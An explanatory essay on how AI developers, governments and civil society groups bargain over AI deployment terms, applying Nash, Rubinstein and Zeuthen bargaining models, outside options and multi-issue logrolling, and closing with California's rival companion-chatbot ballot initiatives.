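# How AI developers, governments and civil society make concessions over deployment

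## What the parties claim and what counts as a concession

A deployment decision is a choice about whether anyone releases or uses an AI system, who may do so, for what purpose and under what limits. One product can involve many of these decisions. For a chatbot that drafts letters for a welfare office, somebody has to decide whether to release the underlying model at all, and whether to publish it for anyone to copy or keep it behind a paid service. The contract has to specify which uses are permitted, which might include drafting letters but not deciding who loses a benefit. Somebody also has to decide which customers can have the chatbot (this office, every office or the police), when it starts, and what safeguards it needs, such as filters, logs and human review. There is also a decision about liability, which determines who pays when a wrong letter costs a family its rent.

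Developers, governments and civil society all make claims on decisions about deploying AI. Civil society here means organised groups outside government and business, such as advocacy groups, unions and professional bodies. A claim is what a party says it is entitled to, which may be more than it wants and is usually more than it would settle for. A party makes a concession when it accepts less than it claimed in order to reach agreement.

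### Who claims what

A developer first claims a commercial interest in selling access widely and soon, because large models cost a great deal to train. It also claims the right to decide who gets its product, what the terms of use forbid, and when to change or withdraw it. The best argument for this control is that the developer has usually tested the system more than any customer has, knows some of the ways it fails, and will face the lawsuits and bad press if it hurts someone. Developers can also argue that a company free to refuse a sale should be free to attach conditions to one. But the company has a financial stake in these decisions, so outsiders struggle to tell a safety limit from a commercial one.

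Governments negotiate both as customers and as lawmakers, and these roles can conflict. As customers, they want capable systems for defence, policing or health, and they do not want to ask a supplier's permission for each use. As lawmakers, they restrict what the same supplier may sell to everybody else. Governments base both roles on lawful authority. Legislatures write the limits, courts interpret them, and voters can remove officials who get them wrong, whereas a software company's policy team is unelected and the company can rewrite its terms of use overnight. Armies also worry that a supplier with a veto might use it during an operation. These concerns are behind the demand for "any lawful use", a contract term that lets a government customer use an AI system for whatever the law permits. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept this term in 2026. Critics reply that law lags behind technology,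 so "lawful" can cover uses that no legislature has considered.

Civil society groups argue from different concerns. A civil liberties organisation argues from rights, a parents' group from safety, and a union from jobs and working conditions, but they tend to share a claim to a say in decisions. Companies and governments also profess to serve the public interest, but Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that there is little agreement about what this requires, so the argument shifts to who decides. They argue that polling the majority does not settle that question, because the majority may never recognise a harm that falls mostly on a marginalised group. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta piloted citizen assemblies, but in such exercises the company still picks the questions and judges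 which recommendations are feasible. Cohen and Suzor want outside groups to be able to challenge decisions as well as advise on them.

It is also unclear whether advocacy groups have a mandate to speak for the public. Like companies, they are unelected, and two groups can speak for the same public while wanting opposite things.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

Most of the terms in bargaining theory are easiest to learn from an example about price. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses a house sale in which Aruna will accept no less than £50,000 and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Those figures are their reservation points, the worst deal each would still accept. Any price in between lies in the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. A sale at any of these prices is a Pareto improvement over no sale, meaning a change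 that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Because many prices would be an improvement, Aruna and Mohan haggle over which one to settle on. If Aruna opens at £69,000 and comes down to £62,000, she has made a concession.

What a party has while talks continue can differ from what it can get by leaving them for good. Aruna still has a house to live in while she and Mohan negotiate. That is her disagreement point, what a party gets for as long as there is no agreement (Muthoo's term is "inside option"). If another buyer has made her a fixed offer of £55,000, that is her outside option, what she can get by leaving the talks for good. She would then be foolish to take £52,000 from Mohan, so her reservation point rises to £55,000 and the zone shrinks. If Mohan then finds an equally good house for £54,000, the zone disappears, because no price suits them both.

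A ministry renewing a software contract has the same two things to weigh. The old contract may continue while the lawyers argue, and a rival supplier may be available. Many civil society groups have nothing to sell and no contract they could refuse to sign, so they look for other ways to make a stalemate worse for the other side. Cohen and Suzor mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. In bargaining terms, this worsened the operators' disagreement point.

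Suppose Aruna and Mohan also have to agree on a moving date. Mohan badly needs to move in by June, while Aruna cares mostly about money, so she leaves early and he pays more. This is logrolling, trading issues so that each party gives way on what it values less. If Aruna refuses to sell to anyone who would demolish the house, however much they offer, she has drawn a red line, a limit that a party says it will not give up whatever it is offered. Mohan can promise to leave the house standing, but once he owns it he might make more money by demolishing it. Aruna may foresee this and refuse to sell. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of agreeing when a party could later profit from breaking the deal. Verification means checking whether a party is keeping its promise. Aruna would only have to drive past the house to check, but AI systems are rarely that easy to inspect.

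The parties still have to choose a price within the zone. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one deal from all the possible deals, and the familiar one is splitting the difference, which here gives £60,000. Mohan might sincerely believe that the fair price is whatever the neighbours got. If Aruna just as sincerely believes in splitting the difference, they have a normative disagreement, meaning that both want a fair deal but use different standards of fairness.

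### Four outcomes that look alike

Aruna is trying to get £69,000, though she doesn't think justice entitles her to it. Parties to a deployment dispute usually do talk about what they are entitled to, which changes what counts as a concession. *What Makes a Good Compromise?* (2012) defines a compromise as a deal in which each party gets less than it feels entitled to, and agrees because it expects something worse without a deal. Suppose a hospital claims the right to publish every error that a diagnostic model makes, while the developer claims the right to keep all of them confidential. They settle on publishing the serious errors after 60 days. Both have made a concession, because each still thinks it was entitled to more.

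The size of a concession is harder to judge, because people inflate their claims. In *Constructive Conflict* (1925), the management theorist Mary Parker Follett described a Massachusetts wage dispute in which the lowest-paid women in the industry earned about $8 or $9 a week and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. The employers still did not know what the workers really thought they should have. If that was $12, lowering the demand to $12 would look like a concession, but the workers would give up nothing they thought they should have. A developer can likewise appear to make a concession by giving up a feature it never planned to launch.

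A firm that capitulates under threat can sign the same contract as one that makes a concession. Suppose a small firm refuses to let the police run its transcription model on prisoners' phone calls. The interior ministry threatens to bar the firm from every public contract in the country, including those with schools and hospitals, and the firm signs. The ministry's threat was to leave the firm worse off than if the two had never spoken. If the ministry had only said it would buy elsewhere, it would have been using its outside option.

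How much a party gives up is a poor guide to which of these has happened. Spang (2025) rejects the philosopher Chiara Lepora's claim that full concessions amount to capitulation. The transcription case supports Spang, because the firm could have dropped its whole objection after new evidence changed its mind, without being threatened. Consent is not a much better test. Baume and Papadopoulos, in *Against compromise in democracy?*, observe that definitions of compromise typically refer to voluntary adjustment, or at least to consent to the terms, but even the threatened firm consented in a weak sense. The difficult cases are those in which a government tells a developer to accept a limit or face a new law. Making laws is a government's job, so this cannot always be coercion. A sensible test is whether ministers would want the law on its merits or are threatening it to extract something unrelated.

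Some compromises only reword the dispute. Suppose a city council and a camera supplier disagree about whether police may run face recognition on live crowds, and they sign a text that allows "proportionate use under meaningful human oversight". If the supplier thinks this forbids the practice and the police chief thinks it allows it, neither has accepted less than they claimed. Asking both whether the text permits scanning a specific football crowd on a specific Saturday would reveal the disagreement. Baume and Papadopoulos cite evidence that vague wording makes legislative reforms much easier to adopt, because no majority would exist for a clear version. That is a decent defence of a vague bill, but it works less well for a deployment decision, because somebody has to decide on match day whether to switch the software on.

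Some cooperation requires no concessions. Follett wanted the window shut in a small room of the Harvard Library, while another reader wanted it open. They opened the window in the empty room next door, which satisfied both of them because the other reader only wanted more air and Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off her. She called this integration, and distinguished it from domination, where one side wins, and compromise, where each side gives something up. A dispute over AI could be settled the same way. A patients' group might object to an automated note-taker because recordings would go to an outside company, while the hospital wants the recordings so that it can check for mistakes. If the developer already sells a version at the same price that runs on the hospital's own computers, the hospital can buy that one without anyone conceding anything.

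Follett thought that only integration settles a conflict, since people who gave up part of what they wanted will come back for the rest. She may be right, but her example of integration, opening a window in the next room instead, worked because that room was empty. If an employer wants software that dismisses staff automatically, and the union objects to exactly that, no solution gives both sides what they want. Follett claimed only that people could often integrate, not that they always could.

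A concession made in good faith can also harm people outside the negotiation. Baume and Papadopoulos stress that the voluntary nature of a compromise protects the parties but not outsiders. For example, a ministry and a developer can both make honest concessions and agree on a system that monitors a third group neither of them consulted.

### Cooperative AI as a research field

Economists and labour negotiators worked on these problems long before AI researchers, whose work on them is called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's programme and defines it as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field also covers organisations such as firms and states. Some of the work is on machine agents that can cooperate, and some is on tools, such as translation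 or voting systems, that help people do so. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's preferences match what its human principal, the one party in charge, intends. Cooperative AI instead takes everyone's preferences as given and is concerned with how several parties, all of whom count, can get along.

Dafoe and colleagues group the problems under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and they use small games to show how each can go wrong. In the example about understanding, one researcher wants to work on a particular problem, and a colleague would happily join in on anything. If the colleague doesn't know this, she may pick the wrong problem, and both lose out even though their interests don't conflict. The Stag Hunt shows why players may also need to communicate, even when they know each other's preferences. Two hunters gain 1 point each if they hunt a stag together,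 but a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2 points. Each needs to know that the other is coming, and they can solve this by telling each other.

Talk stops working when the parties' interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, she scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. If both swerve they get 1 each, and if neither does they get 0. Both can announce that they will drive straight, and both have a reason to pretend not to hear. A driver who could credibly commit to going straight would make the other swerve and so prevent a crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, but a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the other with minus 0.5. If they play only once, both defect. Repeated play, a norm of responding in kind, or a contract with penalties can get them to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues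 count all of these as institutions, in the broad sense of rules that structure behaviour.

The paper is optimistic about how much room there is for cooperation. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, counting only differences in how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. But real disputes do not occur in the same proportions as these possible games, and some common interest does not guarantee a deal. Still, the count gives reason to doubt that a clash between a company and a state must end in one side's defeat.

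More recent work tends to focus on interactions between AI systems. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited research on the risks of large populations of interacting AI agents. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that AI research has focused too much on individual agents and should study the institutions that govern them collectively. Neither is mainly about disputes between a ministry and its supplier, although the four headings fit such disputes well enough.

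Dafoe and colleagues also warn that skill at cooperating can serve coercion, which means getting something from others through threats or force. A party that understands what the other side needs also knows where it is vulnerable, and the methods that make a promise believable also make a threat believable. Parties that cooperate well can also collude against everyone else, as sellers do when they fix prices. Rival developers could collude by agreeing to offer regulators the same weak safeguard. No one can simply remove the coercion, because cooperation sometimes depends on it, as when parties to a legal contract deliberately expose themselves to punishment if they break it.

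Their tentative answer is that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train end up about where they started, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument depends heavily on the gains being broadly distributed. If a ministry and a developer have excellent negotiating tools and the tenants' association affected by their deal has poor ones, the gains in coercive skill do not cancel out. Researchers are also still working out how to separate the two kinds of skill. The Cooperative AI Foundation is funding Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to find practical ways of measuring the capabilities that let AI systems coerce. Some of these capabilities, such as making commitments more credible, are also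 essential for cooperation.

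## How outside options decide who gives way

Any price between £50,000 and £70,000 would suit both Aruna and Mohan, so the zone of possible agreement does not determine which of them gives more ground. Economists have worked on that question since at least 1930. In most of their models, a party with a good alternative concedes less, but how good the alternative has to be before it has any effect varies from model to model.

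In the example used for all of the models, a developer and a ministry are negotiating over a system, and a deal would create 100 points of value for them to divide. The points measure how much each side values the terms it gets, including price, permitted uses and control over updates. Without a deal, the developer gets 20 points from selling the same capacity to other customers, and the ministry gets 40 from keeping its old software. Any split that gives the developer between 20 and 60 points is better for both than no deal.

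### Nash's rule

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) wrote down conditions that an agreement between two rational people should meet, and proved that only one bargaining solution meets them all. He did not try to model offers and counter-offers.

The parties should never settle on a deal if another one is better for both. If their positions are identical, they should get the same, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. Changing the units of one party's utility, a number for how much it values an outcome, should not change the deal, because utility has no natural unit. Nor should removing deals that the two would not have settled on. If they would settle on 40 for the developer and 60 for the other party when every split is available, they should still do so after a new law forbids giving the developer more than 50. Economists call this last condition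 independence of irrelevant alternatives, and at least one rival rule of fairness drops it.

The resulting rule is to calculate each party's gain over its disagreement payoff, multiply the two gains, and choose the deal with the largest product. If the developer gets x points, the product is (x − 20) × (60 − x). A 50–50 split gives 30 × 10 = 300, and a 30–70 split gives 10 × 30 = 300. The maximum is 20 × 20 = 400, at a 40–60 split. When points can pass freely from one side to the other, a quicker way to find this deal is to give each party its disagreement payoff, which uses up 60 points, and split the remaining 40 equally.

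In his proof, Nash measures each party's gains from the disagreement point and rescales them so that the deal with the largest product of gains is worth 1 to each party. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the (1, 1) deal would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set of deals whose gains add up to at most 2. In that set, (1, 1) is the only deal that is both efficient and equal. Removing the extra deals doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

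The gains need not be equal when the parties can't pay each other. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other swap gives a higher product of the two gains. We can't compare the two figures to conclude that Bill did better, because the scales used to measure each person's gains are arbitrary.

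Now suppose a rival supplier raises the ministry's disagreement payoff from 40 to 60. Only 20 points are left to split, so Nash's rule gives the developer 30 and the ministry 70. The developer loses 10 points even though its product is as good as before and the ministry never buys from the rival.

### Patience

Nash's rule leaves out the haggling, which Ariel Rubinstein modelled in 1982. In his model, one party proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round. This can go on forever, and the only pressure to agree is that a later deal is worth less. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys the model and its many descendants.

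Suppose that neither party gets anything until they agree, and that each round of delay takes 10% off the value of a deal. Let x be the proposer's share of the 100 points. The other party could refuse, become the proposer and get x one round later, which is worth 0.9x today. The proposer has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so 100 − x = 0.9x, and x is about 52.6. If the developer goes first, it proposes 52.6–47.4 and the ministry accepts immediately. If each round takes off only 1%, the split is 50.3–49.7. As the time between offers approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 50–50.

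Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if neither side believes a threat the other would not want to carry out. The ministry can announce that it will hold out for 80, but the developer knows that the ministry would rather take 47.4 now than keep refusing.

Unequal patience changes the split a lot. When rounds are very short, a developer that loses value from delay twice as fast as the ministry gets only a third of the points. A start-up that needs a signed contract before its next funding round is in roughly this position. The type of loss also matters. If the developer loses a flat 1 point each round and the ministry a flat 2, and the developer makes the first offer, the developer gets all 100 points. That result is hard to believe for any real negotiation, which is a good reason not to trust the exact numbers from these models too much.

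### Why an outside option is only a floor

If the same 20 and 40 are outside options, the parties get them only if they leave. The parties are equally patient and earn nothing while they talk, so without outside options they would split the points 50–50.

Suppose a developer and a ministry would otherwise split 100 points equally. If the ministry threatens to go to a rival supplier that is worth 40 points to it, the developer can ignore the threat, because the ministry would lose 10 points by leaving. If the rival is worth 60, the ministry would leave rather than accept 50, so the developer has to offer 60 and keep 40. It does not have to offer more, because the ministry has no better alternative.

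| What the ministry has without a deal | Split if this is a disagreement payoff | Split if this is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 40–60 | 50–50 |
| 60 points | 30–70 | 40–60 |

(The developer's share comes first, and the developer has 20 points without a deal in every case.)

The results differ because the ministry loses different amounts by waiting. If its old software is worth 40 points to it during the talks, it loses only what a new deal would add to that 40. It can therefore hold out for the full 40 before the parties split the rest. An outside option is worth nothing to the ministry during the talks, so it protects the ministry from a worse deal but does not improve a deal that is already better than that option.

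A negotiation can involve both disagreement payoffs and outside options. Suppose a supplier and a ministry are dividing 100, with disagreement payoffs of 20 and 40, so Nash's rule gives them 40 and 60. The ministry could also leave for a rival supplier. Under the principle in Binmore and colleagues' survey, a rival offer worth 55 to the ministry makes no difference, while one worth 65 moves the split to 35–65. If both parties can do better elsewhere than under Nash's rule, they will not and should not make a deal.

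The effect of the same rival supplier also depends on how talks might end. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared parties who agree because they are impatient with parties who agree because they fear that talks will break down. In both cases the outcome approaches a Nash solution as those pressures become very small, but the disagreement point is what the parties get while they keep arguing in the first case, and what they would get after a breakdown in the second. Suppose a change of minister might kill the project at any moment, and the ministry would then buy from the rival worth 60. The 60 is then the ministry's disagreement point, and the split is 30–70. If talks end only when one party chooses to leave, the 60 is instead the least the ministry will accept, and the split is 40–60.

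Anyone assessing a rival supplier, such as OpenAI in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, needs to know whether the rival exists, whether switching to it would be better for the customer than the deal on offer, and whether the customer would be without a system during the switch.

The floor result also depends on when a party can leave. It assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve that offer. If a party can instead leave as soon as the other side rejects the party's offer, the model has several possible outcomes, which differ in whether the other side believes the claim "this is my final offer".

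### What happened in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected in *An outside option experiment* that economists often treated outside options "naively" by entering them in Nash's formula as disagreement payoffs. Their experiment compared this conventional method with the strategic prediction, in which an option doesn't affect the deal unless the bargainer would otherwise leave. In the 100-point example, improving the ministry's option from 10 to 40 should get it a better deal under the conventional method but make no difference under the strategic one. In the experiment, the strategic prediction performed well by comparison.

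A later and broader experiment largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied combinations of four factors: how fast value shrank with delay, the outside options, the chance that the talks would end, and who moved first. The players often wasted some of the value available. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. But behaviour did tend to differ more between situations where the theory predicted a bigger difference.

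That is decent evidence that alternatives push deals in the predicted direction, but poor evidence for any particular split. Researchers still disagree about why. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) describe bargaining as still a "black box" after more than half a century of work by economists. Some researchers think the results essentially fit strategic thinking, while others stress that players also care about what the other person gets. A developer that predicts its customer will accept 40 because 40 is rational may therefore be wrong.

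### When the alternative also has to be negotiated

In the example, the rival supplier was worth a fixed 60 points. In practice, the ministry would also have to bargain with the rival, and the outcome would depend partly on what everyone expects from the main talks.

In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) studied a seller who chooses in each round which of two buyers to bargain with. The same mathematics fits a ministry choosing between a developer and a rival supplier. Suppose a deal with the developer creates 100 points and a deal with the rival creates 60. Under the floor rule, a patient ministry gets 60 from the developer, because the rival would give up nearly everything to win the contract. Abreu and Manea confirm this when each party acts the same way in every round, regardless of what happened earlier. If the parties can respond to what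 happened earlier, the ministry can get anything from 50 to 100.

The ministry gets as little as 50 if everyone expects it to go straight back to whichever supplier it has just failed to agree with. The suppliers then barely compete, because refusing the ministry's terms doesn't put the contract at risk. The ministry gets close to 100 if the developer expects that, after a refusal, the ministry will hold long, fruitless talks with the rival before coming back, because the developer then accepts poor terms to avoid the delay.

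The answer returns to 60 if two conditions both hold. A failed round with a supplier must not greatly raise that supplier's chances of winning the contract relative to its rival's, and the ministry must never open talks with one supplier hoping the talks will fail. The first condition is the bigger worry for governments, because a ministry that always returns to its existing supplier may gain much less from having a rival than the rival's offer suggests.

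### Who concedes next

Most people picture bargaining as both sides opening high and then coming down in steps. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the party less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession.

Suppose the disagreement payoffs are again 20 for the developer and 40 for the ministry. The developer proposes a 50–50 split and the ministry proposes 25–75. The developer would lose 25 points by accepting the ministry's proposal rather than getting its own, and 30 (50 − 20) if the talks broke down. Its risk limit, the highest chance of breakdown at which holding out for 50 is at least as good as accepting 25, is therefore 25/30, or about 0.83. The ministry would also lose 25 by accepting the other side's proposal, but it would lose 35 (75 − 40) in a breakdown. The ministry concedes because its risk limit is lower, at 25/35, or about 0.71.

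The ministry gives way, even though it has the better fallback, because it has asked for too much. Its proposal leaves the developer only 5 points better off than no deal would, so the developer has little to lose by refusing.

Under Zeuthen's rule, the party giving way also makes the smallest concession that leaves the other party with the lower risk limit. If the parties move in whole points, the talks start like this.

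| Developer proposes | Ministry proposes | Developer's risk limit | Ministry's risk limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 25–75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | Ministry |
| 50–50 | 31–69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | Developer |
| 48–52 | 31–69 | 0.61 | 0.59 | Ministry |
| 48–52 | 33–67 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Developer |

They keep alternating until the developer proposes 40–60 and the ministry, which has come down to 39–61, accepts. Nash's rule gives the same deal. In *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1956) restated Zeuthen's theory in modern utility terms and showed that it leads to the same settlement as Nash's. Bishop (1964) recounts this result in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*.

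The party with the lower risk limit is always the one whose proposal has the lower Nash product, as the opening proposals show. The developer's 50–50 split has a Nash product of 30 × 10 = 300, and the ministry's 25–75 split has a product of 5 × 35 = 175. The developer's risk limit is 25/30, or 1 − 5/30, and the ministry's is 25/35, or 1 − 10/35. The ministry's limit is lower because 10/35 is larger than 5/30. Multiplying both fractions by 30 × 35 turns that comparison into 300 against 175, which are the two Nash products. Each concession replaces the proposal that has the lower product with one whose product is higher than the other side's, and this continues until the parties reach the maximum product.

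### A protocol for concessions, and how it stalls

The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin turned this kind of haggling into formal rules for software agents in 1994. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) sets out the rules. In each round, both parties make a proposal at the same time. After the opening round, each party either repeats its last proposal or concedes by making a new one that the other side likes better. They reach agreement when one party's proposal is at least as good for the other party as that party's own proposal. If neither concedes in a round, the talks end and each gets its disagreement payoff.

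With a finite list of possible deals, this process always ends, but it can end in failure even when the parties are very close. Suppose the developer proposes 41–59, the ministry proposes 39–61, and the list has no deal between these two, such as 40–60. Their risk limits are equal, at 2/21, so under Zeuthen's rule both should concede, and a coin toss then decides between the two deals. But only one of them needs to concede. This is again a game of Chicken, in which each side does better by holding out if it expects the other to concede, but if both hold out, they lose the whole deal over 2 points.

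*Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes a fix in which each party decides at random, with a calculated probability, whether to concede at this last step. In the example, each would hold out 5% of the time. Neither could then gain by changing its own strategy, but about once in 400 negotiations both would hold out and the talks would fail.

In a much simpler procedure, each party submits one proposal, and the proposal with the higher Nash product wins. If 40–60 were back on the list, both parties would submit it immediately. Endriss asks why anyone would agree to use such a procedure, and a party that doesn't already accept Nash's rule has no reason to.

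### Where real disputes break the assumptions

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. The concession protocol requires similar knowledge, because a party can't deliberately offer the other side something better without knowing what the other side prefers. In a real dispute, the ministry may not know how badly the developer needs the contract, and the developer doesn't want to tell it.

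When preferences are private, a good alternative can hurt the party that has it. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the good. A buyer who values it little can normally show this by being slow to respond, but has less room to delay if the seller might give up and sell on the open market. This makes it harder for the seller to tell the two kinds of buyer apart, and buyers who value the good highly no longer always accept at once. The seller ends up worse off than with no alternative.

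Parties can also lie about which deals are possible. Endriss gives the example of two postal workers who both have letters for the same two addresses and want to share the walking. If both are honest, each can expect to save 3 units of distance. If one of them hides a letter, the rule that maximises the Nash product gives him the easier trip. He saves 4 and his colleague saves 2, and he can still deliver the hidden letter on the way. A developer could try the same by hiding an existing obligation to another customer.

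Nash's 1950 theory doesn't cover cases in which one side can affect the other's welfare without its consent, as governments can. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. Each party first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and those commitments set the disagreement payoffs. Suppose the ministry threatens to bar the developer from all other public work. This would cut the developer's disagreement payoff from 20 to 0 and the ministry's from 40 to 30. Nash's rule then gives the developer 35 and the ministry 65, instead of 40 and 60. The ministry gains 5 points because carrying out the threat would hurt both sides but hurt the developer more. This result holds only if the ministry has bound itself to carry out the threat.

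Disagreement payoffs can also change during the talks, for example when a ministry pays its bills late or a developer is slow with technical support. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, each party's payoff in a period without agreement depends on how both behave in that period. Even fully rational and fully informed parties can then take a long time to agree, which never happens in Rubinstein's basic model.

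Deployment terms are also harder to divide than points. A contract either permits a use or forbids it, and there may be no sensible option in between. Rubinstein's model gives a unique answer only when the players can make fine divisions. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and a round of delay costs them less than 1%, then any division can be an equilibrium.

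The biggest gap is probably the number of parties. Rubinstein's result no longer holds when the deal also needs the consent of a third party, such as a union. Binmore and colleagues report an example by the economist Avner Shaked in which three players take turns to propose and both of the others must accept. Every possible division can be an equilibrium, as long as each round of delay removes no more than half the value.

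With more than two parties, even the meaning of "concession" becomes unclear. Endriss lists seven possible definitions, including a proposal that is better for every other party, one that is better for at least one of them, one that raises the others' combined benefit, and one that is worse for the party making it. If a proposal only has to be better for one other party, a developer can switch back and forth between a proposal that the ministry prefers and one that the union prefers. Each switch would count as a concession, so the talks could go on forever.

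## Trading one issue for another

When a developer and a ministry divide 100 points, each can gain only what the other loses. But a deployment deal usually covers several issues, and the parties rarely care about them in the same proportions. Both can then gain by trading concessions on different issues (logrolling), as Aruna and Mohan did when she moved out early in return for a higher price.

In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), the American industrial relations scholars Richard Walton and Robert McKersie distinguished distributive bargaining, which divides a fixed sum, from integrative bargaining, which looks for terms that benefit both sides. Most talks between unions and employers involve both, and each makes the other harder. A union has to reveal which issues matter most to it before anyone can find a good trade, but an employer who knows this can demand more in return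 for conceding them.

In *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a way to score trades across issues. Each side gives points to every possible outcome on every issue, then adds up the points for each package of outcomes. A package is efficient if no other package would give one side more points without giving another side fewer. Raiffa thought that real negotiators often settle for inefficient packages.

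### A trade over three issues

Suppose a developer and an advocacy group are negotiating rules for a chatbot that children use. They disagree about liability (whether families can sue the developer), audits (whether independent inspectors check the chatbot) and advertising to minors. Each side divides 100 points among the three issues according to how much it values winning each one.

| Issue | Developer | Advocacy group |
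|---|---|---|
| Liability | 60 | 30 |
| Audits | 10 | 50 |
| Advertising to minors | 30 | 20 |

If they split every issue evenly, each side gets 50 points. If the developer instead wins on liability and the group wins on audits and advertising, the developer gets 60 points and the group gets 50 + 20 = 70, so both prefer this to the even split.

The group should concede liability first and audits last. In the table, the developer gains 2 points for every point the group loses on liability, 1.5 on advertising and only 0.2 on audits. Conceding advertising alone would give the developer 30 points and leave the group with 80. Conceding half of liability would give the developer the same 30 and leave the group with 85. The developer's points are not comparable with the group's, but the order of the three ratios stays the same whatever scale each side uses.

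The two sides can still bargain over advertising. If the group concedes liability and half of advertising, perhaps by allowing adverts that don't use anything the child has told the chatbot, the split is 75–60. If it concedes all of advertising too, the split is 90–50, and the group does no better than under the even split.

Adding up points like this assumes that the issues don't affect each other, which is doubtful here. An audit that finds a dangerous fault is worth more to the group if families can use the finding in court. Once the group has conceded on liability, winning on audits may no longer be worth 50 points.

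In *Social Perception in Negotiation* (1990), Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie tested whether people find such trades. They gave each negotiator a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth on several issues. Some issues could be traded against each other, and on others both sides wanted the same outcome. The researchers asked negotiators to estimate the other side's points. Most began by assuming that the other side's interests were directly opposed to theirs on every issue. Those who corrected this assumption mostly did so in the first few minutes, and negotiators with more accurate estimates earned more points. Some pairs failed to agree on an outcome they both wanted.

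A developer who makes this mistake assumes that the group shares its values of 60, 10 and 30. Conceding audits then appears to move 10 points from the developer to the group, and every package seems to total 100. The developer sees nothing to trade and accepts a 50–50 split, which leaves it with 10 fewer points and the group with 20 fewer than they could have had. Thompson and Hastie's negotiators had clear instructions about what they valued, but members of a real advocacy group may disagree about the points or refuse to put a number on a child's right to sue.

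The table leaves out everyone who isn't negotiating. Suppose families value liability at 70, audits at 20 and advertising at 10, and want the same outcomes as the group. The even split is worth 50 points to them and the trade only 30. The trade is a Pareto improvement for the two negotiating parties, but it leaves the families 20 points worse off.

### California's rival ballot measures

California's dispute over companion chatbots involved liability, audits and advertising. Companion chatbots can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that can include general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The state legislature passed two bills on them in 2025, and *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes what happened to each.

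The first, Senate Bill 243, required operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they knew that a user was a minor, they also had to disclose that the chatbot was an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. People injured by a violation could sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The second, Assembly Bill 1064, would have prohibited operators from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, sponsored the bill. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

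In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first bill and vetoed the second. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent", but thought the bill might amount to a total ban on minors using these products. He promised to work with legislators on another bill the following year.

Californians can put a proposed law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures, and Common Sense filed such an initiative on 22 October (Ballotpedia, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*). According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, in *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), it would have banned the riskiest AI products for children, set up a state system of audits with a public database, and made schools ban internet-connected devices during school time. The state could have sought $25,000 per violation. Families of harmed children could have sued for $5,000 per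 violation, up to $1 million per child, or for three times their actual losses if that was more.

OpenAI filed a rival initiative on 5 December that largely repeated Senate Bill 243, which was already law. The news site CalMatters reported that each initiative contained a clause under which the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, and critics called OpenAI's move manipulative. The filing worsened Common Sense's alternative to a deal, because the group could now pay for a campaign, persuade most voters to support its measure, and still lose to a weaker one.

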